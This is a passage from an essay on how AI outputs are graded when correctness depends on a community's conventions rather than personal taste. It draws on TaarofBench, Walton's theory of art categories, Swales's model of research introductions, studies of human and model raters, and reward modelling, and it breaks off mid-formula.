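TaarofBench, the test by Gohari Sadr and colleagues, has 450 role-play scenarios. Each gives a setting, two roles, some background and an opening remark, and the model has to reply. The researchers took 30 types of taarof from 15 academic and cultural references and wrote down the expected behaviour for each scenario. GPT-4 produced variations of the original scenarios, and five native Persian speakers reviewed the whole set.

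Taarof is the right response in 70 percent of the scenarios and out of place in the rest, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. An employee whose boss offers to pour him some coffee should decline at first. But a chief executive should not refuse when an employee has brought everyone a traditional tea from her culture, because the employee might feel slighted.

GPT-4 graded the replies. It did not have to know anything about taarof, because it saw the expected behaviour and only had to decide whether the reply met it. The researchers labelled 50 replies themselves and agreed with GPT-4 on 94 percent of them. They also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people in three equal groups, one of which consisted of heritage speakers, who typically learn a language from their family in a country where most people speak another. These are the shares of replies that met the expectation:

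| Who replied | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama trained further on Persian text. All date from 2024, so their scores do not show how well current models handle taarof.

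Even then, the models could do better than these scores suggest. When the researchers put the scenarios in Persian, DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6 to 68.6 percent where taarof was expected, and GPT-4o gained 33 points. Twelve worked examples in the prompt raised Llama 3's score from 37.2 to 57.6 percent on a set of test scenarios. Training the model on pairs of better and worse replies raised its score to 79.5 percent, close to the native speakers' score. That last gain may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-4 wrote some of the training replies and also did the grading.

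A general measure of politeness missed most violations of the Persian norm. Polite Guard, a program that classifies text by politeness, rated 84.5 percent of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 percent of them met the norm. The replies that failed were typically gracious but accepted an offer immediately, as the foreigner did in the taxi.

Some replies followed the norm for a bad reason. In one scenario, a woman offers to pay for dinner and her friend is supposed to insist on paying. GPT-4o did insist, but explained that it was customary for the man to pay, although nobody had said that the friend was a man. Taarof calls for the same insistence whether the person offering is a man or a woman. A grader who checks only whether the reply insists will give it full marks and miss the false statement about the custom.

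### Which community should supply the graders

The non-Iranians in the study would have made poor graders of taarof, and adding more of them would not have helped. Their replies had an agreement score of 76 percent within the group, but met the norm in only 42 percent of the cases that called for it. They agreed partly because they shared foreign assumptions. In one scenario, a guest declines chocolate and the host insists, "I won't take no for an answer." The expected response was to accept out of respect, but one participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!" Agreement between raters is therefore weak evidence that they are right, unless they belong to the community whose rule is in question.

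Native speakers missed the expected answer in almost a fifth of the taarof cases, which is puzzling if Iranians' own attitudes and conduct determine what is correct. Some speakers may have misjudged the situation. But some expected answers may also be wrong, since they came largely from academic and cultural sources, which may be out of date or too general. Looking at each scenario separately can show which happened. If only one native speaker in eleven departs from the expected answer, she has probably made a mistake, but if nine do, the expected answer is probably wrong and a larger group of native speakers should decide on a new one.

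The heritage speakers may have scored 60 percent because they learned Iran's rules imperfectly, or because Iranian families abroad have developed somewhat different rules. The scenarios were set in Iran, so people who live there are the best judges of them. For a dinner among Iranian families in Toronto, heritage speakers might be better judges than someone who has never left Tehran.

A task must therefore make clear which community's rule applies. The researchers removed the words "in Iran" from the scenarios and found that this hardly affected the larger models, which they took as a sign that the models often ignored the location. But without a location, the right answer is no longer obvious, because a passenger in London who accepts a free ride from a friendly driver has done nothing wrong.

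Graders do not always have to belong to the community, because GPT-4 could apply expectations that Iranians had checked. This works when someone can write down what the rule requires in a particular case. For implicit norms, such as how close to stand, members of the community have to judge the examples.

Even local judges may disagree when the question is less routine. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) compares advice from several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with advice given on a Danish radio programme, where a panel of usually three guests discusses listeners' dilemmas. Across 3,023 dilemmas, Mistral Small 3.2, a much smaller model, agreed with the panels most. But each dilemma has about eight suggested courses of action on average, so a model that recommends something else has not necessarily broken a Danish norm.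 Kostiuk and colleagues also note that the guests, who are often celebrities or politicians, may avoid controversial opinions on air. That caution is less of a problem for studying what Danes expect to hear in public than for studying what they privately think.

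## Genre norms and works that break them

Breaking a rule of etiquette usually meets with disapproval, but a painter or novelist sometimes wins a prize for breaking a rule of her genre. A genre is a recognised kind of work, such as the detective story, the sonata or the research article, that people bring expectations to. Readers can fairly complain if a detective story never reveals the murderer, but they don't expect this of many other genres. A grader therefore has to know a work's genre and what it means to break a norm in that genre.

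### How a category changes what people see

The best-known account of this comes from the philosopher Kendall Walton, in *Categories of Art* (1970). Many philosophers of art at the time were formalists, who held that a critic should judge a work only by what she can see or hear in it. Walton replied that what she sees or hears depends on the category in which she perceives the work. Relative to a category, he sorts a work's features into three types:

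| Type of feature | Bearing on membership of the category | Example for paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helps to make the work a member | A flat surface |
| Variable | None | What the picture shows |
| Contra-standard | Tends to disqualify the work | Parts that move |

People tend to ignore standard features, but contra-standard features can shock. Nobody sees a marble bust as a pale man cut off at the chest, because busts normally have one colour and end at the chest. In Walton's most famous example, a society has no paintings but has an art form called "guernicas". Every guernica has the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* when seen from the front, but its surface rises and falls like a relief map, in a different way for each work. Picasso's painting looks violent and dynamic to us, but it might look cold or dull to people who grew up with guernicas, since they have seen those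 figures many times and the surface is flat.

Walton thinks these people would be wrong about Picasso's picture, because they would be perceiving it in the wrong category. He lists four considerations that help to make a category the correct one for a work:

1. The work has many of the category's standard features and few contra-standard ones.
2. The work is better, or more interesting or pleasing, when people perceive it in that category.
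3. The artist intended or expected people to perceive it in that category.
4. The category was well established in the society where the artist made the work.

Walton gives no formula for weighing these considerations. *Categorizing Art*, Sen's dissertation reconstructing the argument, describes a case where two of them conflict. Arnold Schoenberg composed twelve-tone music before his society recognised any such category. Someone listening for a traditional key would hear chaos. Walton thinks it is correct to hear the music as twelve-tone, because Schoenberg clearly intended it that way.

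Only the fourth consideration is about collective acceptance. If Walton is right, an artist can help make a category correct for her work before anyone else accepts it, whereas nobody can turn paper into money by intending people to treat it as money. Sen gives the community a larger role, treating genres as clusters of rules for appreciating works and holding that the artist's intention does not settle which genre applies. Using Guala's theory of institutions as rules in equilibrium, Sen argues that people can reform genres as they can other institutions.

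Walton's examples are mostly things to look at or listen to. In the 2020 symposium that Cavedon-Taylor introduced, *“Categories of Art” at 50*, the philosopher Stacie Friend extends the account to literature. One of her examples is a passage from Simon Schama's history *Rough Crossings*, in which Granville Sharp's conscience revolts at the thought that he supplied bayonets for the battle of Bunker Hill. Readers who take the passage for part of a novel will find nothing odd in being told what Sharp was thinking. A reviewer praised Schama for plunging readers into the action, and readers who know the book is a history may admire the technique too, or may ask how Schama could know Sharp's thoughts.

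### What a genre is for

Walton's account does not explain why a genre has its standard features. Carolyn Miller, a scholar of rhetoric, offered an answer in her 1984 essay "Genre as Social Action". As Miller (2015) later summarised it, a genre is a typical response to a recurring situation and is defined by the action it performs rather than its form. When someone dies, for example, mourners gather and somebody has to speak about the dead person. People have come to recognise the eulogy as the usual way to do this. A speech of the right length and solemnity that listed the dead man's debts would fail as a eulogy because it would not do what the mourners came for.

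NC State University (2014), where Miller taught, concludes that nobody can write a final list of genres, since old ones die and new ones appear as people's needs change. In a later chapter, Miller explained that she wanted to ground genre in the conventions a society establishes as ways of "acting together". This fits Walton's fourth consideration well, and it adds a test his list lacks, which is whether a work does the job people use the genre for.

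### The introduction to a research article

Research articles show how this works in practice. Their authors keep facing the same situation: they have a new result, and their readers have far more articles to read than time to read them. The linguist John Swales examined a large number of published articles and found that authors typically open with three "moves", or stages of argument. He called the pattern "Create a Research Space". UMass lists the steps within each move:

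| Move | Steps an author can take |
|---|---|
| Establish a territory | Claim that the topic is important, make general statements about it, review earlier research |
| Establish a niche | Point out a gap, raise a question, dispute an earlier claim, continue a line of work |
| Occupy the niche | State the purpose or announce the study, give the main findings, outline the article |

According to the teaching guide *Introductions*, a 2004 version by Swales and Christine Feak makes it optional to claim that the topic is important, but obligatory to review earlier research and establish a niche. *Research Article Introductions in Cultural Studies* gives "however", "little" and "overlook" as examples of words that tend to signal the second move.

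Here is an invented opening that makes all three moves, with its references left out:

> Bus companies spend many hours a week returning lost property. Earlier surveys have found that passengers leave more umbrellas behind on wet days. However, little is known about days when the rain stops while people are travelling. This article compares umbrella losses on 40 such days with losses on 40 days of steady rain.

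The first two sentences establish the territory, the third establishes a niche and the fourth occupies it. Another author might open an article on the same study like this:

> Last March a man got off the number 12 bus and left his green umbrella on the seat beside me. The rain had stopped, and he walked away swinging his arms. I still have the umbrella. We examined 80 days of records from a lost property office.

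This opening is livelier, and its last sentence announces a study. But it mentions no earlier research, and a reader cannot tell what question the records should answer. It fails as the introduction to a research article, although it might be a good start to a magazine feature. In Walton's terms, the anecdote is contra-standard for the research article but not for the feature. A grader has no basis for a mark without knowing which of the two the writer was asked for.

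An opening can also include every move and still make a false claim. If a dozen researchers have already studied days when the rain stopped, "little is known" is false, even though it establishes a niche. Checking the claim takes a search of the literature, just as checking the cases in the Georgia divorce order took a search of the law reports.

Swales was describing what authors did, but teachers soon began to use his description as advice. Writing Point, a Czech university's writing site, calls the model "prescriptively powerful as well as descriptively fitting". Claremont Graduate University's *Creating A Research Space [CARS] Model* (2020) tells students that the most effective introductions follow this pattern. Students who take the advice write more articles that fit the model, so the description probably strengthens the norm it describes. AWELU's *Structure of introductions*, from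 Lund University, turns the moves into a checklist but warns that not all disciplines follow them exactly. The model is still only evidence of the norm, so if philosophers accept introductions that begin with a puzzle and review no earlier work, such an introduction is correct in a philosophy journal even if it doesn't meet the checklist.

### How genre differs from citation format

Genre norms differ in kind from the citation format that the same article has to follow. No rulebook settles how to write a detective story as the Bluebook does for citations, and thousands of different openings could make Swales's three moves. Genre membership also comes in degrees, because a work can lack one standard feature and make up for it with others, whereas a citation with one wrong comma fails an exact match.

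A citation is correctly formatted if it follows the format, but an introduction that makes all three moves can still be dull or confusing. Because the moves serve a purpose, an author can defend a breach by showing that it serves the purpose better. She might argue, for instance, that readers will grasp her question sooner from a story than from a literature review. A lawyer who puts the page number before the volume number has no comparable defence, since the standard order is arbitrary. The contrast isn't absolute, because lawyers defended "(cleaned up)" as useful, and it spread.

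### Mistakes, deliberate effects and new genres

The author who began with the green umbrella may not have known how research articles begin, in which case she made a mistake, or she may have known the norm and broken it to startle her readers. Yves Klein broke a norm deliberately when he made paintings in a single colour. Sen reports that Walton counts the single colour as contra-standard for traditional painting, and it shocks only viewers who expect something else. This effect depends on the norm staying in force, since Klein's pictures would shock nobody if every painter used one colour.

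Breaking a genre's norms can also start a new genre. Shelby Moser (European Society for Aesthetics, 2014) describes how this happens on Walton's account. Objects fixed to the surface were once contra-standard for paintings. As artists made more works with attached objects, people came to recognise collage and assemblage as separate categories, in which such objects are standard and a flat surface might look odd. Moser's example is Robert Rauschenberg's *Bed* (1955), which has depth when we see it as a painting but would look flat as a sculpture.

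The artist's knowledge and intentions at the time determine whether breaking a genre norm was a mistake or a deliberate effect, and nothing that happens later can change that. But whether the work starts a new genre depends on what other people do next, so a beginner's mistake could start one if enough people copied it, and a brilliant experiment could have no imitators. A grader who sees the work on its first day can ask about the artist's intentions, but can only guess whether it will start a genre.

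### Does later acceptance make the earlier work good?

A work that its first critics hated does not become good because audiences later come to love it. Suppose a twelve-tone piece baffles everyone at its first performance and delights concert-goers thirty years later. If acceptance made it good, then it was a bad piece for thirty years and improved without a note changing, and it would become bad again if audiences went back to preferring tonal music. Accepting the genre also doesn't make every work in it good, since concert-goers who accept twelve-tone music can still find many twelve-tone pieces feeble.

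More plausibly, acceptance only changes the category in which people judge the work. The first audience heard wrong notes because it was listening for a key. Later audiences hear the piece as twelve-tone music and can judge whether it is a good example. Accepting the genre gives them a standard that a particular work may fail to meet.

Acceptance may matter even less where the artist intended the new category. On Walton's view, it was correct from the start to hear Schoenberg's music as twelve-tone, though fewer listeners could do so at first. Madeleine Ransom, another contributor to the symposium that Cavedon-Taylor introduced, thinks people learn to perceive categories by encountering many examples. That would explain why the critics she mentions mistakenly judged the first fauvist paintings by impressionist standards, as they had no other fauvist paintings to learn from. Acceptance matters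 more when the founder of a genre broke the rules by accident, because there was no intended category to discover.

One difficulty with this view is that almost any bad work might look good in a category designed to fit it. The green umbrella opening could be the finest example of "research articles that begin with an umbrella". Walton's second consideration would favour that category, but the third and fourth count against it, since the author presumably didn't have it in mind and nobody had established it. Aesthetics Today's *Are there correct categories for perception of art?* (2014) rejects the whole approach, calling it a fallacy to expect objectivity from placing a work in its correct category. That criticism has some force where Walton's considerations conflict, because he doesn't say how to weigh them, but much less against an article that its author, journal and readers all take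 to be a research article.

Later acceptance does make it true that the earlier work founded a genre. Critics may count this as an achievement, though a clumsy work can also found a genre.

### How trained writers and general readers grade AI fiction

People's scores for AI-written fiction can mix judgements about the kind of work with reports of what they enjoyed. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, partly separated the two. They asked 28 writers, almost all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions, including 20 sample excerpts from each author. For 30 living authors, they also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on each author's complete works.

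Judges then compared a human passage with an AI passage on the same content, without knowing which was which. For one question, they chose the better-written passage overall. For the other, they also saw the author's own version and chose the passage that better captured that author's style. The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Together they made 10,920 judgements.

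The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage. The percentages for prompted models are calculated from the odds ratios that Chakrabarty and colleagues report. Agreement is Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

| AI and question | Trained writers chose AI | General readers chose AI | Agreement, trained writers | Agreement, general readers |
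|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, style | 29% | 51% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Prompted, quality | 27% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned, style | 74% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 58% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.12 |

The style question is close to a question about genre, since Walton counts "paintings in the style of Cézanne" as a category. Readers could also check style against the author's own passage. For quality, each reader had to choose a standard, which might be the norms of literary fiction or simply personal taste. Readers might therefore agree more about style than about quality. Trained writers did so when judging the prompted models but not the fine-tuned one, which suggests that they shared a standard for quality too. General readers agreed little on either question.

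All three models date from 2024, so the prompting results are a poor guide to what current models can do. The models' age makes the fine-tuning results more striking, because even an old model won over trained writers once fine-tuned.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examines the reasons that judges gave. It used the same 28 writers and task, with 131 lay judges, so its results are not independent confirmation. Lay judges often praised a passage because it flowed well or was easy to follow, while the trained writers wrote more about the narrator's perspective, the characters' inner lives and particular images. One lay judge, faced with an imitation of David Foster Wallace, asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long". Very long sentences are a well-known, standard feature of Wallace's style, so the complaint is mistaken as a criticism of an imitation,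 even though the judge can't be wrong about disliking them.

The trained writers' standard also belongs to a community. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who describes how American writing programmes moved from the slogan "Show, don't tell" to "Find your voice". Writers trained elsewhere, or in the 1940s, might have chosen differently. The experts' agreement is therefore good evidence of what this community values in literary fiction, but it doesn't show that other readers are wrong to enjoy something else. The experts also didn't always follow their own standard. When one of them learned that she had preferred AI passages, she said she had been "looking primarily for just readability".

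Other researchers have found similar splits. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) groups readers by the features they reward, and one group, mostly lay readers, values accessible and varied language. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) reports that literary experts and general readers disagreed about Spanish-language microfiction, and recommends combining both groups in evaluations. Asking both is sensible, but averaging their scores would hide whether a story failed as microfiction or only bored people who don't read the genre.

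A written rubric can also be designed for a different genre from the work it grades. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which AI stories passed three to ten times fewer creativity tests (TTCW) than stories by successful professional authors. The tests assume professionally edited stories of about 1,000 words or more. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that several of them test for material that short stories do not contain. A 200-word story may therefore fail such a test without being flawed.

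Even a rubric for the right genre may be hard to put into words for a model judge. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had one model label texts according to a criterion and a second model try to infer the criterion from the labels. They tested about 1,200 criteria and estimated how more capable models would do. Models could already convey local patterns, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. Stronger models might also be able to convey coherence across a whole story, but they seemed unlikely to convey criteria such as "comic voice". People agreed moderately or strongly on 76 percent of the criteria in that last group. A model judge could therefore probably check an introduction for Swales's three moves, but readers who know the genre would still be better judges of a comic voice.

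## Personal taste compared with convention when AI outputs are graded

People who know comic writing can judge whether a story has a comic voice, but only each reader can say whether it makes them laugh. Evaluations often record both kinds of judgement as numbers on the same scale and average them in the same way. The average can be a good estimate of whether a reply is polite, but there may be no single right answer to whether a joke is funny.

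A convention-dependent task has a correct answer under an accepted rule, while success in a taste-dependent task depends on one person's response, such as laughing at a joke or finding an explanation clear. The two kinds of task differ on five questions:

| Question | Convention | Taste |
|---|---|---|
| What does the standard attach to? | A rule that a community accepts | One person's response |
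| Can a rater be wrong? | Yes, about the rule or the instance | Not about her own response, though her score may misreport it |
| Can one expert outweigh many raters? | Yes, if she knows the rule better | No, except as a predictor of someone's response |
| What does disagreement show? | A mistake, a different rule, or a case the rule leaves open | Usually that people differ |
| Whom does the result hold for? | Everyone to whom the rule applies | That person |

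One Iranian is a better guide to taarof than forty foreigners who all think it is charming to accept a taxi driver's offer of a free ride immediately. But even an expert on etiquette is wrong about a rule if nobody follows it or expects others to. An expert on comedy can at most predict what Maria will find funny, and her reaction determines whether the prediction was right.

Maria's score can still be a poor record of her taste. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers, and ten of them came back three days later to judge the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again 73.9 percent of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6 percent of the time when they had called it "slightly better". Some may have changed their minds, and others may never have had much of a preference. *RLHF May Not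 Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters' answers range from reports of stable preferences to responses with no preference behind them. So a grader who wants to know a person's taste has reason to ask that person more than once, which is different from asking more people.

### Two sets of scores

Suppose five people rate the guest's "No, thank you, it was delicious" for politeness from 1 to 10, and five people rate a joke for how funny they find it.

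| Output | Scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite reply | 8, 7, 8, 2, 8 | 6.6 | 8 |
| Joke | 9, 9, 1, 1, 2 | 4.4 | 2 |

The person who gave the reply a 2 comes from a community where refusing food is an insult. If the question is whether the reply was polite at that dinner, the grader should leave her score out, which raises the mean to 7.75. Her score may be right for a dinner in her own community.

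The grader can leave out her score because of where she comes from, but not because it is low. A grader who drops every low score will always find agreement among the rest. If she were a local, the grader should ask why she gave a 2, because she might have misheard the guest or noticed a sarcastic tone that the others missed.

Coming from elsewhere also doesn't disqualify a rater on every question. A survey of everyday norms in 90 societies found that what people consider appropriate varies more between situations than between cultures (Mälardalen University, *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms*, 2025). People all over the world think it inappropriate to listen to music on headphones at a funeral, so an outsider could judge that case well. She is a poor judge of the guest's reply because the two communities have different rules about refusing food.

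Two people loved the joke and three did not, and none of their scores needs correcting. The mean of 4.4 is at least 2.4 points from every individual score, so it doesn't represent anyone's opinion. The median of 2 is close to three people's scores but doesn't reflect how much the other two loved the joke. The mean could still help a comedian choose one joke for a whole room, but it wouldn't measure how good the joke really was.

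### What an average estimates

Averaging works well when everyone is trying to measure the same thing. Suppose each rater's score *x* is the right answer *m* plus an error *e* of her own:

x = m + e

If the raters' errors are independent and centred on zero, they tend to cancel out when the ratings are averaged. The typical error of the mean is one rater's typical error divided by the square root of the number of raters, so quadrupling the number of raters halves it. These assumptions are reasonable for locals judging the guest's reply. They fail if the raters share a mistake, as a panel of outsiders might, because averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone makes.

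With the joke, each person has a value *t* of her own:

x = t + e

Adding raters now gives a more accurate estimate of the average of everyone's *t*, but it doesn't improve the estimate of Maria's *t*. Only more answers from Maria, or from people whose tastes are known to resemble hers, would improve that estimate.

One set of scores can't show whether people disagree because of personal taste or because they follow different conventions, since a divided response to a joke may look just like a response from two communities with different manners. Anthropologists have a method for this problem called cultural consensus theory, which needs many people to answer many questions. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) explains how it works. The researcher measures how closely each pair of people agrees across all the questions, then tests how much of that agreement a single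 common pattern can explain. If the pattern explains most of the agreement, the people probably share what amounts to an answer key. The researcher gives each person a "competence" score for how closely they match the pattern, and gives more weight to people with higher scores when estimating the key.

An eigenvalue measures the strength of a pattern. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb that the first pattern's eigenvalue should be more than three times the second's. It applies the test to panels in which a language model plays four people from one country, and one model's panels had a median ratio of 23.3. That ratio could reflect a shared culture or the fact that one model produced all the answers.

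Passing the test doesn't prove that a convention exists either. If nearly everyone likes sweet food and dislikes bitter food, their ratings will follow one pattern even without any rule about what to enjoy. Pothugunta and Lalor also warn that a high competence score means agreement with the majority rather than better cultural knowledge. A minority with its own rules of politeness would look incompetent if the researcher tested everyone together.

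Disagreement can also come from inattention. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) describes an experiment that recorded people's mouse movements as they read and compared two responses. Disagreement was more common when reading paths were long and looping. Such records may help separate careless or uncertain answers from real differences of opinion, which look the same in a table of scores.

### How well models predict the average rating

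If locals' ratings are estimates of a shared norm, a model that predicts their average should be good at judging manners. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They then had 555 people in the United States each rate how appropriate the behaviour was in 50 of the scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 9.

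The researchers asked four models to estimate the average rating for each scenario. They then compared each model's typical distance from the true average with that of each participant. These are the results when the models' estimates are rounded to whole numbers, the only kind participants could give:

| Model | Average distance from the mean rating | Participants who were further away |
|---|---|---|
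| GPT-4.5 | 0.75 | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.88 | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.95 | 96.0% |

Without rounding, GPT-4.5 was closer to the average than any of the 555 participants. But the comparison is less fair than it looks, because the participants were giving their own ratings, not trying to guess the average. Suppose half think kissing at the cinema deserves a 7 and half think it deserves a 2. The average is 4.5, so a model that answers 4.5 has no error, while every participant is 2.5 points away, even if they all reported their own opinions perfectly.

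Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ. They defend the comparison by assuming that people who rate appropriateness are mainly reporting what they take the shared norm to be, and only secondarily their own preference. This is plausible for fighting in church, where few people would consult their own tastes, but less so for kissing at the cinema, which someone might rate as appropriate because she doesn't mind it, even though she knows that others do. The models' prompt, which the researchers based on the participants' task, refers to a subjective "impression" or "feeling" of appropriateness, and people could read that as either the shared norm or their own preference.

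A better test is to ask people to estimate the average too. The same four researchers did this with 320 people in a follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*. The six models they tested still clearly outperformed the average person, so the unequal tasks don't fully explain the earlier result. Many people gave extreme answers even when they were asked to estimate an average. But they made different mistakes, and averaging their estimates greatly improved accuracy.

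Averaging the models' estimates helped little, because their mistakes were similar. In the 2025 study, correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60 and averaged about 0.5. For example, participants rated reading in church 6.43 on average, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73, and two of the other three models were also at least 1.5 points too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people were thinking of hymns and scripture, while the models treated reading as a private activity that might disturb the service.

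The effect of shared errors is easy to calculate. If *n* graders make errors of the same typical size, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two graders' errors, averaging leaves this share of one grader's error variance (the average squared error, if errors centre on zero):

ρ + (1 − ρ) / n

For four independent people, *ρ* is 0 and the share is 25 percent. For four models with a correlation of 0.5, it is 62.5 percent, and even a thousand such models could not bring it below 50 percent. In a related problem described in *Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025), only a minority of the models tested showed gender bias individually, but their combined answers were significantly biased. A developer who replaces one model judge with a panel of five should therefore expect much less improvement than from adding four people. The follow-up study got its best results by combining people's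 estimates with models'.

### Why an average rating is not yet a norm

Even a perfect prediction of the average would leave out some of what a grader needs to know. An average of 4.5 for kissing at the cinema could mean that nearly everyone finds it slightly awkward or that the public is sharply divided, and it doesn't show whether anyone would object. If some participants imagined reading a prayer book in church and others a thriller, they could all accept the same rule and still give very different scores. Where people misjudge one another's opinions, as in the example of the veil, the average of their private views may even suggest the wrong norm.

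The average also depends on the population surveyed. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used the survey of 90 societies, in which more than 25,000 people rated 150 scenarios, to test how well GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could estimate each society's average. The models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the real averages did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were more permissive. For a typical scenario, the correlation between estimated and real averages across societies was between 0.23 and 0.33, although it was higher for kissing and flirting. Asking in the local language helped a little.

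When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their ratings for the United States, and the United States came second for the fourth. These ratings did not match Americans' actual answers especially well, so the models seem to default to their own picture of America. The survey relied on convenience samples, mostly of students, but the results hardly changed when the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about students. Developers have since released stronger models, but anyone who uses a model to judge manners should still name the community and check some of the model's verdicts with people who live there.

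### What to ask the raters

Graders can avoid some of these problems by deciding what they want raters to report. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive labelling, which asks people for their own beliefs, from prescriptive labelling, which asks them to apply a written guideline. The researchers had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, and gave each group different instructions. Agreement is again measured with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

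| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines on hate speech | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The last group answered the same question as the group with guidelines, whether a post met the criteria for hate speech, but its members agreed with each other no more than people who gave their personal feelings. Telling raters to apply a standard evidently isn't enough if they don't know what the standard is.

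If raters disagree when applying a guideline, this suggests that someone has misapplied it or that it is unclear, and the organisers should find out which. If raters are reporting their own beliefs, disagreement may be what the researcher wanted to find. High agreement on a guideline shows that raters can apply it, much as agreement between citation checkers would show that they can follow the Bluebook. It doesn't show that the guideline matches what a community considers hateful.

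Many conventions have no written guideline, and asking people what they personally believe doesn't reliably reveal the convention. Graders can instead ask people what others in their community would expect. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) discusses such questions in the context of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of training chatbots on people's judgements. Coyne describes three roles for raters, who can extend the developers' own judgements to new cases, provide evidence about something, such as a community's views, or exercise authority as representatives of the public.

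Raters who stand in for a model's developers need to be chosen differently from raters who report a community's standards. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early chatbot model, its researchers said they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they counted it against applicants for the rating job if they agreed with the researchers less than 75 percent of the time. That makes sense for the first kind of rater, but it would defeat the purpose of a study of community standards, because it removes people who disagree with the developers.

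*Omni-Reward* (2025) takes a similar approach to written criteria. A small group of PhD students compared outputs against explicit criteria, and the researchers discarded 15 percent of the samples because the students could not agree. This is a sensible way to test whether a model follows clear instructions. In a study of which jokes people enjoy, however, discarding those samples would remove the most informative cases.

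Coyne thinks that for community standards, graders should record the proportion of people on each side, because division in the community is part of what they want to know. I think this is right when the members themselves are divided. But if the only dissenter is an outsider, "80 percent polite" misdescribes the guest's reply. Coyne also suggests that developers may settle questions of style, such as whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, because no tone is objectively correct and the product is theirs. Developers may have the right to choose a tone, but that doesn't make it a good one for a user who finds it grating.

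### One reward model or many

Developers usually turn people's judgements into a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a reply, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. The usual formula, as *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) presents it, gives the probability that someone prefers reply A to reply B as:

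P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here *r* is the reward for each reply, and σ converts any difference in reward into a probability, which is 0.5 when the rewards are equal. The model uses the same *r* for everybody, so it cannot represent Maria and her neighbour wanting different things.

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) imagines that 60 percent of raters prefer direct answers and 40 percent prefer answers with careful caveats. A shared reward model can fit these choices by scoring direct answers about 0.41 higher, since σ(0.41) is 0.6. A chatbot trained to get the highest reward will give everyone direct answers, including the 40 percent who prefer caveats. Separate reward models could satisfy both groups. Gârbacea argues that training on averages serves a hypothetical "average user" who represents no real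 person well.

This argument is convincing for taste but not for conventions, though Gârbacea lists differing politeness conventions among the reasons for personalisation. If a foreign user asks how to reply to a taxi driver in Tehran who has offered him a free ride, the right answer depends on what Iranians expect, and a model trained on the user's own preferences might tell him to accept. One shared standard for each community would serve him better, provided the model knows which community he is dealing with.

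Gârbacea considers the objection that personal models would destroy shared standards, and replies that developers can personalise tone, length and format while keeping factual accuracy and safety the same for everyone. Conventions need a category between what is personalised and what is the same for everyone, because they vary from place to place but not with the user's taste.

Some researchers keep one model but have it predict how much people will disagree. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes models that estimate the spread of scores as well as the average, using data that preserve the raters' disagreements. Such a model could predict that people will disagree about the joke, but not whether Maria would laugh at it.

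Personal reward models could, in principle, but the evidence that they work on real people's choices is mixed. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15 to 30 percent on LaMP, a test of personalised language tasks. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found no reliable benefit in two large collections of preferences. Their method represents a reply as a list of numbers *e* and gives each user *u* this reward:

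r(u) = e · V(w + d(u))

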